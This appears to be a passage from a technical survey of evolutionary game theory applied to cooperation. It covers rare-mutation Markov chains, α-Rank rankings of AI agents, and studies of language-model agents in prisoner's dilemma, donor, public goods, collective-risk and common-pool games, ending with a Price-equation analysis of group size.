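The other two takeovers, always-defect replacing tit-for-tat and always-cooperate replacing always-defect, practically never happen. Balancing the flows for always-defect and always-cooperate gives

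$$0.040\,w_D=0.87\,w_C,\qquad (0.87+0.006)\,w_C=0.016\,w_T.$$

The population spends 71% of its time playing tit-for-tat, 28% playing always-defect and 1% playing always-cooperate. For the same payoffs, the replicator equation predicts universal defection if the population starts with few enough tit-for-tat players, or if always-cooperators have time to replace them.

The shares reflect how long each strategy lasts before another replaces it. Tit-for-tat replaces a population of defectors after about 25 mutants on average, and always-cooperate replaces a population of tit-for-tat players after about 64. The first defector to appear in a population of unconditional cooperators usually takes over.

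With the same payoffs, the result changes a lot with population size:

| Agents | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 62% | 6% |
| 100 | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

Among 1,000 agents, tit-for-tat must spread from one agent to about 65 before selection starts to favor it, and it succeeds only 0.04% of the time. Always-cooperate has no such threshold against tit-for-tat, so its chance of success stays near 1%. Cooperation therefore breaks down about as easily as before but is much harder to restart.

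The amount of cooperation also depends on the assumption that all mutations are equally likely. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012), reasonable alternatives led to less cooperation, both in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game with punishment. In the 100-agent example, if only one in ten mutants among defectors plays tit-for-tat, instead of one in two, the time spent with tit-for-tat falls from 71% to 34%, and defection rises to 66%. Among AI agents, cooperation could take far longer to return if operators who abandon an exploitative set-up mostly write another exploitative one.

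### When mutation is too frequent

A common rule of thumb for the chain is that the population size times the mutation rate should be well below one, but Adami and colleagues consider this too lenient. They cite a stricter condition for beneficial mutations,

$$2N\mu\ll\frac{1}{\ln(Ns/2)},$$

where s is here the mutant's average advantage. They equate this condition with their limit of roughly 1/N², but the two can be far apart. For 1,000 agents and a 10% advantage, the formula puts the boundary at about one mutation in 8,000 copies, while 1/N² is one in a million.

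The lower limit is safer for the cycle because always-cooperate is only slightly better than tit-for-tat. Between equal strategies, a successful takeover takes about N² steps in the Moran process and about twice that under the Fermi rule, where an agent copies an equally successful agent only half the time. For 100 agents, that is 10,000 to 20,000 steps. Strategies that can coexist take far longer to settle, so mutation would have to be even rarer.

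### Large populations can still lose a strategy

A large population follows the replicator equation closely as long as every strategy has many users. But the equation's path may pass through states where one strategy is almost extinct, and a few chance events can then decide the outcome.

Adami and colleagues show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores -2 and a tie scores 0. In the replicator equation, the population spirals away from an equal mix of the three strategies. It gets closer each time to all scissors, then all rock, then all paper, but no strategy disappears. In a simulation with 1,024 agents, one strategy permanently replaced the others, and chance determines which one survives.

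More agents delay this only slightly. With x, y and z for the three shares, the payoffs imply

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(xyz)=-1+3(xy+yz+zx).$$

The right side is zero at the equal mix and negative everywhere else. Once the spiral has widened, one strategy has nearly all the users most of the time. The right side is then close to −1, so the product xyz shrinks by a factor of about e per unit of time. While every strategy has at least one user, the product can't be much below 1/N², so the time to the first extinction grows roughly as 2 ln N. Multiplying the population by 1,000 adds only about 14 units of time.

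Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, studied much larger populations. Their agents meet in groups of 50. Cooperators contribute to a public good and defectors do not. Punishers contribute and also pay towards an institution that fines the other two types. The institution needs about ten punishers in a group to work. In four runs with 10,000 agents and the same starting mix, punishers took over twice, cooperators once and defectors once.

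This starting mix was almost exactly on the boundary between mixes that lead to punishers and mixes that lead to defectors, so small fluctuations were bound to affect the outcome. Runs from other starting mixes followed the replicator equation closely. But under that equation, defectors can always invade a population of cooperators, so in the run that cooperators won, the last defector must have disappeared by chance.

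A second setting shows the same problem but depends less on the exact starting mix. The fine for cooperators is so low that they earn more than punishers, and the replicator equation predicts universal defection from any mix of all three types. Defectors decline quickly at first, because when half the population punishes, a defector in a large group earns about 1.85 less than a cooperator. Meanwhile, cooperators displace the punishers until the fines stop. The equation predicts that the few remaining defectors then take over, but in a finite population they may already have died out.

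Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated up to 20,000 agents, half of them punishers at the start. Cooperators were almost certain to take over if their initial share was $0.2\,M^{-0.15}$, where M is the population size. That is 5% for 10,000 agents and, if the pattern continues, 2.5% for a million. Starting with fewer cooperators helps them because the punishers last longer, which gives the defectors more time to die out. Even after cooperators take over, a single new defector could invade.

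### Ranking AI agents by their share of time

Cycles are also a problem for anyone who ranks AI agents. If agent A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a single skill rating hides this. α-Rank, a method that Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2019, treats each trained agent as a strategy and ranks it by how much time the rare-mutation chain spends on it. The method has four steps:

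1. Play the agents against each other and record their average payoffs.
2. Give each position in the game its own population, in which everyone uses the same agent. A state of the chain lists one agent for each position.
3. Introduce a different agent into one population while the others stay fixed. Its payoff advantage v is then constant, so with m players and selection intensity α it takes over with probability $(1-e^{-\alpha v})/(1-e^{-\alpha vm})$.
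4. Compute the stationary distribution and rank the agents by their shares.

Symmetric games need only a single population. As α grows, the chance of a takeover approaches one for a better agent and zero for a worse one, while an equally good agent keeps its neutral chance of 1/m. The chain then moves only to agents that are at least as good as the current one, until it reaches a state, or a cycle of states, that it can't leave. In rock-paper-scissors, the chain spends a third of its time on each strategy.

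The 2019 paper applied the method to Go, chess, simulated football and poker. Among versions of the Go program AlphaGo, the full version, with its policy network, value network and simulated playouts, received practically all the weight, because in the limit an agent that beats every other one can't be replaced. For AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, several versions saved late in training shared the weight.

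The limit ignores margins of victory, so an agent that beats every rival 51% of the time gets the same score as one that beats them all 99% of the time. Small measurement errors can therefore change the ranking. In 100 games with no draws, an agent with a true win rate of 53% would lose more games than it won about a quarter of the time, which would reverse one of the chain's transitions. Mark Rowland and colleagues later worked out how many games a reliable ranking needs and how to concentrate play on the uncertain pairs.

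The method is also difficult to apply to large games. The number of states is the number of agents raised to the power of the number of positions, so ten agents in a six-player game give a million states. For this reason, Yaodong Yang and colleagues criticised the original claim that the method was tractable and proposed an approximation for larger games.

The ranking can also depend on how one takes α to infinity. In ten-round matches between tit-for-tat and always-defect, each strategy is the best reply to itself. If α is infinite, the chain can leave neither mutual tit-for-tat nor mutual defection. With a large but finite α, it leaves mutual defection far more easily, because a mutant there loses only 1 point by switching, compared with 16 for a mutant in mutual tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat therefore gets nearly all the weight. Some implementations instead make α infinite and give every losing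 switch the same small probability, so the two strategies tie.

A high rank also doesn't mean that an agent is good for the others. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, α-Rank gives defection all the weight, although two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Paul Muller and colleagues later used α-Rank in training, to weight the opponents that new agents learn to beat. In games like this one, this could produce better exploiters, so a developer who wants cooperative agents would need to measure joint payoffs as well. Marc Lanctot and colleagues have since proposed ranking agents with voting rules instead, treating each task as a voter.

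### Language models at rising stakes

The chain also predicts how behaviour changes with the size of the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues, 2026) compared this prediction with the behaviour of five language models. The models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which players try to keep their penalties low. Each player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives no penalty and the cooperator receives 10. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by a factor λ, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000.

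Multiplying all payoffs by a constant λ changes only the speed of the replicator equation. In a finite population using the Fermi rule, however, the effect of payoffs depends on the product βλ, so larger payoffs mean stronger selection. One study computed the Markov chain for 100 agents with β = 0.1, a 5% chance of error in each action, and four strategies: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Always-defect's share rose from 27% at the smallest λ to almost 100% at λ = 100. Its share was also higher at the largest λ than at the smallest in all 80 combinations of population size, β and error rate tested.

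These calculations needed 200-digit arithmetic at the largest scales. With ordinary precision, the computer rounded the fixation probabilities to zero or one, so the chain had two states it could never leave and no unique answer. α-Rank has the same difficulty in its limit.

For each model, the researchers ran 2,000 games between two copies of it, in five languages and with instructions to be cooperative or selfish. They then labelled each agent with the strategy its moves most resembled. The table gives the percentage of agents labelled always-defect. The last column is the average for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B, calculated from the published figures.

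| λ | Chain | All five models | Grok 4.20 | GPT-5.4 Nano | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27 | 44 | 67 | 46 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 40 | 46 | 34 | 39 |
| 0.25 | 45 | 27 | 9 | 23 | 34 |
| 1 | 61 | 28 | 11 | 28 | 33 |
| 10 | 97 | 27 | 8 | 24 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 28 | 9 | 18 | 38 |

Overall, defection by the models fell as stakes grew, whereas in the chain it rose. Grok and GPT account for the fall, since defection by the other three models rose slightly on average. Almost all of the fall also happened below λ = 0.25, so the data don't show models becoming steadily more cooperative as stakes grow.

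The labels are fairly rough because most games matched none of the four strategies exactly. Still, a simpler count supports the same conclusion. The share of agents that never cooperated fell from 21% at the smallest scale to 9% at the largest.

In an earlier version of the study, Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large at three scales. All three models cooperated more at λ = 1 and λ = 10 than at λ = 0.1, which they attributed to alignment training and human-like reasoning. The newer results make that explanation less convincing, since a general effect of alignment training should appear in more than two of five models. Huynh and colleagues now only describe the gap and say their design can't identify its cause.

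They offer four possible explanations. One is that models process fractions differently from whole numbers, which would fit the changes being concentrated at small scales. In a check on Gemini, adding a decimal place changed cooperation by about 1 percentage point, while raising λ from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 10. This counts against a simple formatting effect in Gemini, but nobody ran the same check on Grok or GPT.

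Another possible explanation is that the story and the instructions stay the same while the numbers change, so the influence of the text relative to the numbers may shift. At λ of 0.1 or less, Gemini cooperated 46 points more often when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger scales, it cooperated 22 points less often under the selfish instruction. Training differences between companies could also matter, since Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale. This odd result suggests that some models may have misunderstood the task. The Arabic and Chinese prompts could have added to the confusion, because they listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward.

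The fourth explanation, that models have learned how people respond to stakes, looks weakest. People's responses are usually modest and appear when the stakes are large relative to their income, whereas Grok's cooperation rate rose from 44% to 82% between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.25. Grok's opening moves varied even more across scales than its later moves, so much of the effect must come from the prompt rather than from what happens during the game.

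None of this refutes the evolutionary prediction, because the models in these games did not copy each other's strategies. The prediction also depends on what λ represents. If λ only changes the units, as from pounds to pence, owners would have no reason to copy more readily, so β would fall as λ rises and the chain would predict no change. It would predict more defection only if larger payoffs made owners respond more strongly to differences in earnings.

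The models' cooperation might not last if owners did start copying. All five models followed their own previous action more closely than their partner's. Grok was 69 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperating than after defecting, but its partner's previous action made a difference of only 19 points. At the largest scale, 79% of Grok's games most resembled always-cooperate, a strategy that the first defector usually replaces in the 100-agent chain.

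## Language-model agents that inherit strategies across generations

A language model can read the past strategies that earned the most and write its own version of them. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies populations that change in this way. Agents became generous in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while giving declined in all five runs with GPT-4o. The causes of these changes are harder to establish than in a Moran process, because the agents rewrite the strategies they inherit.

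### Reputation in the donor game

Twelve agents, all using the same model, start with 10 units of a resource each and play for 12 rounds. Every round pairs them at random as donor and recipient, and they swap roles in the next round. The donor gives up any amount it chooses, and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so no agent can repay a partner directly. The agents know that the best-performing half will survive, but not how many rounds there will be.

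This is a donation game in which the donor gives up c and the recipient gains b = 2c. If donors knew nothing about recipients, giving would only lower their own payoff, and the replicator equation would predict that it disappears. Indirect reciprocity can change this, because helping one agent makes others more likely to help the donor later. In its simplest version, image scoring, agents give to those who have given to others. This strategy can resist agents who never give if qb > c, where q is the probability of knowing the recipient's record, so here q must exceed one half.

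Image scoring has the same weakness as tit-for-tat, since agents who give to everyone can spread by drift until selfish agents can invade. It also harms the reputation of a donor who refuses to give to a selfish recipient. More sophisticated norms treat that refusal as justified, but to apply them, agents must know something about how the recipient's earlier partners behaved.

Vallinder and Hughes show each donor a short chain of past donations. The chain lists the share of resources that the recipient, A, gave to B in the previous round, the share that B gave to C in the round before, and the share that C gave in the round before that. If A gave B little, and B had given C little, A may have been punishing B. When the chain included only A's donation, cooperation increased less with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no longer emerged with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

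Newer models may judge such refusals differently. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) finds that most model families are moving from image scoring towards simple standing, a norm under which refusing to help a disreputable recipient does not damage a donor's reputation. Nearly all the models' judgements also varied with the gender and apparent cultural background of the people involved. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies public gossip as the source of reputation, an extension that Vallinder and Hughes had suggested.

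### Three models, five runs each

After the last round, the six agents with the most resources survive. Recipients in that round have an advantage, so the agents play the game twice, with the final roles reversed the second time, and are ranked by their average resources. Six new agents then see the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to modify this advice into strategies of their own. A run lasts ten generations.

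Average resources rose reliably only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no clear trend, and several of its runs improved before collapsing. In a short conference version with the same title, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) plot the runs on scales that go up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

These scales exaggerate the differences in behaviour, because each donation doubles and the recipient can then pass it on. If everyone gives the same share of its resources in every round, the average at the end is:

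| Share given | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

By the same calculation, the tops of the three scales correspond to giving about 81%, 55% and 21%.

The published examples of Claude's strategies suggest how generosity could come to benefit the giver. Because roles alternate, the next donor an agent meets sees what that agent has just given. Donations are doubled, so an agent gains by giving one more unit if the next donor gives more than half a unit extra in response. The three first-generation examples average the donations in the chain, so an agent's own donation counts for a third. If the two agents have similar resources, an extra unit brings back about two thirds of a unit. The three tenth-generation examples put 76% to 90% of the weight on the recipient's own donation, so an extra unit brings back at least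 one and a half units. GPT-4o's tenth-generation examples start by giving 1% or 6%. These few examples can't show how common the changes were.

In another version of the game, donors could also spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's resources. This option raised average resources substantially with Claude, changed them little with GPT-4o and lowered them substantially with Gemini. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. If these rates cover both games in every generation of all five runs, there were 7,200 encounters per model, and Claude agents punished about four times. The threat of punishment may have been enough to raise Claude's average, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them. But Claude's runs varied so much that the increase could also be due to chance.

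### Rewriting instead of copying

An agent's survival here depends only on its rank, not on the size of its payoff as in the Moran process. The top six agents survive, whether sixth place leads seventh by 1 unit or 1,000. Multiplying everyone's final resources by ten would not change which agents survive, whereas the same scaling would strengthen selection under the Fermi rule.

Each newcomer also reads six strategies and writes a new one rather than copying one exactly, so half of every later generation consists of mutants. The fixation formula doesn't apply, because it assumes a strategy stays the same while it spreads. Survivors keep their strategies and can advise one group of newcomers after another. Every newcomer reads every survivor's advice, so one long-lived agent can influence the whole population.

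Rewriting can change behaviour even when selection pushes the other way. Let m be the average donation in one generation, s the average among its survivors and n the average among the newcomers. If agents gave the same amount whoever they met, the next generation's average would be (s + n)/2, and the change would be

$$\frac{s+n}{2}-m=(s-m)+\frac{n-s}{2}.$$

The term s − m is the effect of selection, and (n − s)/2 is the effect of rewriting. If the survivors give 2 percentage points less than average but newcomers give 12 points more than the survivors, donations rise by 4 points even though selection favours selfish agents.

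Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves. In their best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Selection may also have contributed, since it favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations of the Claude run but only two of the GPT-4o run. Separating the two effects would require a control run without selection.

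*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports such a control in a different setting. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems without interacting, and new agents received rewritten versions of existing agents' prompts. In a market that fined wrong answers and replaced bankrupt agents, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When the researchers chose both the removed agents and the parents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, that rise is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it is about half as large as the rise in the market. Rewriting could therefore account for a good part of the increase in the Claude donor games. Choosing the survivors at random in those games would test this directly.

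### How a few founders make runs diverge

The three Claude runs that became cooperative started with average donations of 50%, 53% and 54% in the first generation. The two that failed started at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum of initial cooperation to avoid mutual defection, which would resemble an invasion threshold. The five runs fit this suggestion, but if the starting level made no difference, the two failures would still have the two lowest starts by chance one time in ten.

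The number of founders can explain why the starts differ. The five averages have a mean of 49.6% and a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. An average of 12 independent agents varies less than a single agent by a factor of √12, so individual agents would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 × √12, or 14 points. Suppose the threshold is 48.5%, halfway between 47% and 50%. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the share of runs that start above the threshold depends on the number of founders:

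| Founders | Standard deviation of the starting average | Runs that start above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.2 points | 60% |
| 120 | 1.3 points | 80% |
| 1,200 | 0.4 points | Over 99% |

The same model and prompt can easily produce opposite outcomes with 12 founders, whereas nearly every run with 1,200 would have the same outcome. Five runs are too few to tell which outcome that would be. If the true mean were one point below the threshold instead of one point above it, nearly all the large populations would fail. The calculation also treats the agents as independent, although they react to each other's donations during the game.

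Selection removes six of the 12 founders before any newcomer has read their strategies. If only one founder has a useful idea that doesn't yet affect its score, the idea has a 50% chance of being lost at this point. If two founders have it, the chance is (6/12) × (5/11), or 23%.

Each new prompt had a single parent, so Pilgrim and colleagues could count surviving lineages directly. Of the 20 founders, an average of 6.7 still had descendants at the end when removal was random, compared with 5.1 in the market that fined errors. In a second market, which charged for each token of output but not for errors, the average was 1.3. In eight of its ten runs, every final agent descended from one founder.

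Accuracy in the token market fell from 37% to 10% because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. Cooperation could decline as a similar side effect if checking a partner's reputation uses tokens.

### Reproduction by average score

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tests language models against coded strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each type of agent gains or loses members according to its score, but agents don't rewrite strategies. Most tournaments started with 24 agents: two each of ten coded strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. Every pair played a match with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and the models knew which.

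Each tournament had five phases. Between phases, the number of agents of type i changed from $N_i$ to

$$N_i\left(\frac{F_i}{\bar F}\right)^2,$$

rounded to a whole number and adjusted to keep the total constant. $F_i$ is the type's average score per move, and $\bar F$ is the average of these scores across types. Squaring the ratio strengthens selection.

The last two columns show how many Google and OpenAI agents were in the final phase:

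| Google and OpenAI models | Chance of ending | Most common types in phase 5 | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | Win-stay, lose-shift (6), grim trigger (5) | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | Tit-for-tat (3) | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | Bayesian (7) | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | All equal (2) | 2 | 2 |
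| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | Gemini (16), suspicious tit-for-tat (8) | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, with a random player reintroduced each phase | 10% | Bayesian (4), generous tit-for-tat (4) | 3 | 2 |

Grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects. The Bayesian strategy guesses which of four simple rules its partner follows and plays the best response. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies its partner's previous move. A seventh tournament had a 10% chance of ending and started with four agents of each of five types. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Bayesian strategy finished with six agents each, Claude 3 Haiku with five, GPT-4o mini with three and the random player with none.

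Gemini's win when matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round agrees with the deterministic theory. The chance of another round was 25%, below the 50% that tit-for-tat needs to resist defectors under these payoffs. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% and died out.

No type gained or lost an agent in the 25% condition of the tournament with the newer models, so Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this condition as an equilibrium "sweet spot". But rounding can produce this stability, because a type with two agents gains a third only if it scores about 12% above average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. In a population of 2,400, with 200 agents of each type, a difference of just over 0.1% would be enough to add or remove an agent, and the replicator equation would respond to any difference.

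Each tournament ran only once, so small differences in the final counts, such as three agents against two, could easily be due to chance. The result at 75% is more convincing because the two models behaved so differently.

### What the models' reasons show

The models gave a reason for each of their nearly 32,000 moves, and two language models coded a 10% sample for whether each reason mentioned how long the match might last. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that 94% of Gemini's reasons and 76% of those from OpenAI's models mentioned this. Their counts for the separate conditions add up to only about 70% and 58%, though Gemini's share is still higher. With a 75% chance of the match ending, 146 of Gemini's 148 coded reasons mentioned its length, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-4o mini. One of GPT-4o mini's explanations noted the 75% chance but gave building trust as the reason to cooperate.

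Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model's reasoning determines its move and doesn't merely justify it afterwards. In one of their examples, Gemini wrongly calculated that a match would last four rounds, when the average was 1.33, and then cooperated, which it rarely did in that tournament. This is suggestive, but the wider evidence is mixed. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated 87% of the time when it mentioned the match length and 85% when it didn't. With a 25% chance, the figures were 63% and 82%. Editing the length in a model's reasoning and checking whether its move changes would be a better test.

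### How stable rankings of developers are

Vallinder and Hughes found the most cooperation with Anthropic's model, followed by Google's and then OpenAI's. In contrast, OpenAI's models cooperated more than Google's in all seven tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in 95.8% of its moves in the only tournament that included it, close to GPT-4o mini's 95.7%.

The studies used different games and mostly different models, so both rankings could be right. Later results suggest that neither is a lasting property of the developers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares 25 models and gives these cooperation rates for the prisoner's dilemma:

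| Developer | Older or smaller models | Newer or larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: 50.3% | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |
| Anthropic | Two Haiku models: 39.3% and 39.8% | Four Sonnet and Opus models: 69.0% to 71.5% |

GPT-4o mini is ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, as in the tournaments, but Gemini 3 Flash is ahead of both newer OpenAI models. Anthropic's lead holds only for its larger models. Cooperation ranges from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's, so the developer predicts little without the model's size and version, although the study calls it the dominant predictor of cooperation.

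Cooperation also depends heavily on the game. GPT-4o mini cooperated in at least 87% of its moves in every tournament, compared with 50.3% here. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 77% to 93% when the chance of ending was 10% or 25%, compared with 28.5% here.

Some patterns of play have lasted better than the rankings. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in the last round, which fits the earlier finding that Gemini adapts to the expected length of a match. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated more than half the time even in the last round. OpenAI's reputation for trust has not held up as well, since GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

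Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four newer models, whereas OpenAI had placed last in the donor game. Such comparisons also depend on method. In Zúñiga Bolívar's study of Chinese models, cooperation was the most common outcome in six of twelve cases before the partial recoding and in nine after it.

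None of these later studies repeats the donor game with inherited strategies, so they don't show whether newer Claude models would still build up cooperation in that game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it, because it finds that imitation in large groups leads to mostly selfish populations with newer small models from all three developers.

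## Hundreds of language-model agents in small and large groups

An agent that contributes to a shared project can't stop cooperating with just one defector, as a tit-for-tat agent can in two-player games, because withholding its contribution hurts the whole group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by Richard Willis, Jianing Zhao, Yali Du and Joel Leibo, simulates 512 users whose agents face this problem in random groups of 4 or 64. After users had repeatedly copied peers with higher payoffs, groups of 4 achieved 57% to 91% of the attainable welfare, depending on the game, while groups of 64 achieved only 4% to 23%.

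These figures come from a revision that used three models. The original February 2026 version used six models and a different copying rule, and some of its results were quite different.

### Three games for many players

Each game lasts 20 rounds. In every round each of the n agents cooperates or defects. Let $n_c$ be the number of cooperators, and let $d_i$ be 1 if agent i defects and 0 if it cooperates.

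In the public goods game, an agent keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions double and everyone gets an equal share:

$$\pi_i=\frac{2n_c}{n}+d_i.$$

A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four and 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. Everyone earns 2 units if all contribute and 1 unit if nobody does.

In the collective-risk game, which *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) also uses, the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute:

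$$\pi_i=\begin{cases}2+d_i & \text{if } n_c\ge n/2\\ d_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Average payoffs are highest when exactly half the group contributes and lowest when the number of contributors is one short of half, because every contribution is then wasted. Universal defection wastes no contributions, so its average payoff is above the minimum, 14% of the way from the lowest to the highest in a group of four and 24% in a group of 64.

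In the common-pool game, agents harvest a stock S that starts at 4n. Defectors take twice as much as cooperators:

$$\pi_i=\frac{S}{2n}(1+d_i).$$

The remaining stock S′ then grows to S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/4n), up to a maximum of 4n. If everyone shows restraint, half the stock remains and grows back to 4n, so each agent earns 2 in every round. If everyone overuses the stock, each agent earns 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards, an average of 0.2 per round.

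For a single round of the public goods game, the replicator equation predicts universal defection at both group sizes, because a contributor always gives up more than it gets back. In the collective-risk game, contributing increases an agent's payoff if the group is exactly one contributor short, but it does so on average only if this happens more than half the time. In random groups of four, the chance that exactly one of the other three contributes is never above 4/9, and in groups of 64 the chance of being exactly one contributor short is never much above 10%. The equation therefore predicts universal defection in this game too.

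### What the models wrote

As in the experiments with 12 agents, the models wrote complete strategies, which then ran as code. The revision uses Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote Collective and Selfish strategies from prompts with four near-synonyms for each attitude, such as "benevolent" and "opportunistic". The agents could see how many of the others had cooperated but not which ones.

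The wording had some effect. For all three models in the common-pool game, strategies written for the word "collective" resembled the Selfish strategies more than the other Collective ones.

Selfish strategies often cooperated when other players did. Willis, Zhao and colleagues publish the most typical public goods strategy for each model and attitude. Gemini's Selfish strategy defects at first, but may contribute once at least half the group has, and then continues while it earns at least 1. Claude's defects for two rounds, then contributes with a probability that rises with the number of other contributors. GPT's starts contributing after at least half the others have done so for two rounds in a row, and stops permanently after two consecutive poor rounds. All three defect in the last round.

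Before letting users copy each other, the researchers mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in different proportions and measured welfare. In the revision, Gemini's strategies maintained welfare best, particularly in the public goods game. The researchers attribute this to its Selfish strategies, which were more likely to cooperate in the first round.

The February version, which called the second attitude Exploitative, describes these tests with older models:

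- In the public goods game, all-Exploitative groups using Claude Haiku 4.5 earned the minimum. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini needed a Collective majority before welfare rose above that of an all-Exploitative group. DeepSeek R1 did well even without Collective agents.
- In the collective-risk game, Claude and Gemini did best with about half of each attitude, since extra contributions add nothing once half the group contributes. GPT-5 Mini did extremely badly in groups of 16 or more. Some of its strategies followed a rota that the other agents knew nothing about, and then defected to punish agents for missing their turn.
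- In the common-pool game, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 Mini all came close to the worst outcome unless most agents were Collective. Only Claude reached the maximum at every group size, and only when every agent was Collective.

### Where copying leads

In the evolutionary simulations, each user has a model and an attitude. Agents play four games per generation in freshly drawn groups, and users then copy better-paid peers by the Fermi rule with β = 1. The researchers ran each condition 100 times for 2,000 generations. In the table, 0% is the worst possible average payoff and 100% the best:

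| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, these percentages are also the share of moves in which agents contributed. The 23% in the collective-risk game is slightly below the 24% that universal defection would have scored. The few contributions agents made in those groups were mostly wasted.

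Willis, Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of small groups to group selection. Some small groups consist entirely of Collective agents, and these earn so much that many users copy them. Random drawing produces more such groups when groups are small. If half the users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four is all Collective, compared with one in about 18 quintillion groups of 64. The explanation works only if this effect is large enough to outweigh the advantage that defectors have inside mixed groups.

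### The Price equation

George Price, who helped to found evolutionary game theory, also devised an equation that separates these two effects. Let $p_i$ be the share of contributors in group i, $\bar p$ their share of the whole population, and $w_i$ the group's average payoff divided by the population's average. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives the change from one generation to the next as

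$$\Delta\bar p=\mathrm{Cov}(w,p)+\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta p).$$

The covariance is positive if groups with more contributors earn more. The other term is the average change within groups, with more weight on groups that earn more. This second term is negative in the public goods game because defectors earn more than contributors in every mixed group.

Take one round with multiplier 2, and suppose users copy others in proportion to their payoffs. A group's average payoff is $1+p_i$, so the covariance is the variance of $p_i$ divided by $1+\bar p$. When groups form at random, that variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)/n$. Within a group, defectors earn exactly one unit more than contributors, so the contributors' share falls by $p_i(1-p_i)/(1+p_i)$. Averaging over groups and adding the two terms gives

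$$\Delta\bar p=\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{1+\bar p}\left[\frac1n-\left(1-\frac1n\right)\right].$$

If half the population contributes, the changes in percentage points are:

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the contributors' share across groups | 25 | 6 |
| Change from selection between groups | +4.2 | +0.3 |
| Change from selection within groups | −12.5 | −16.4 |
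| Total | −8.3 | −16.1 |

Contributions therefore still decline in groups of four, but about half as fast. With multiplier 2, they would increase only if more than half of the total variance lay between groups, but when groups are drawn at random, only 1/n of it does. For a general multiplier k, the bracket becomes −(1 − k/n). Contributing spreads in random groups only if k is larger than n, and then there is no dilemma, because contributors get back more than they put in.

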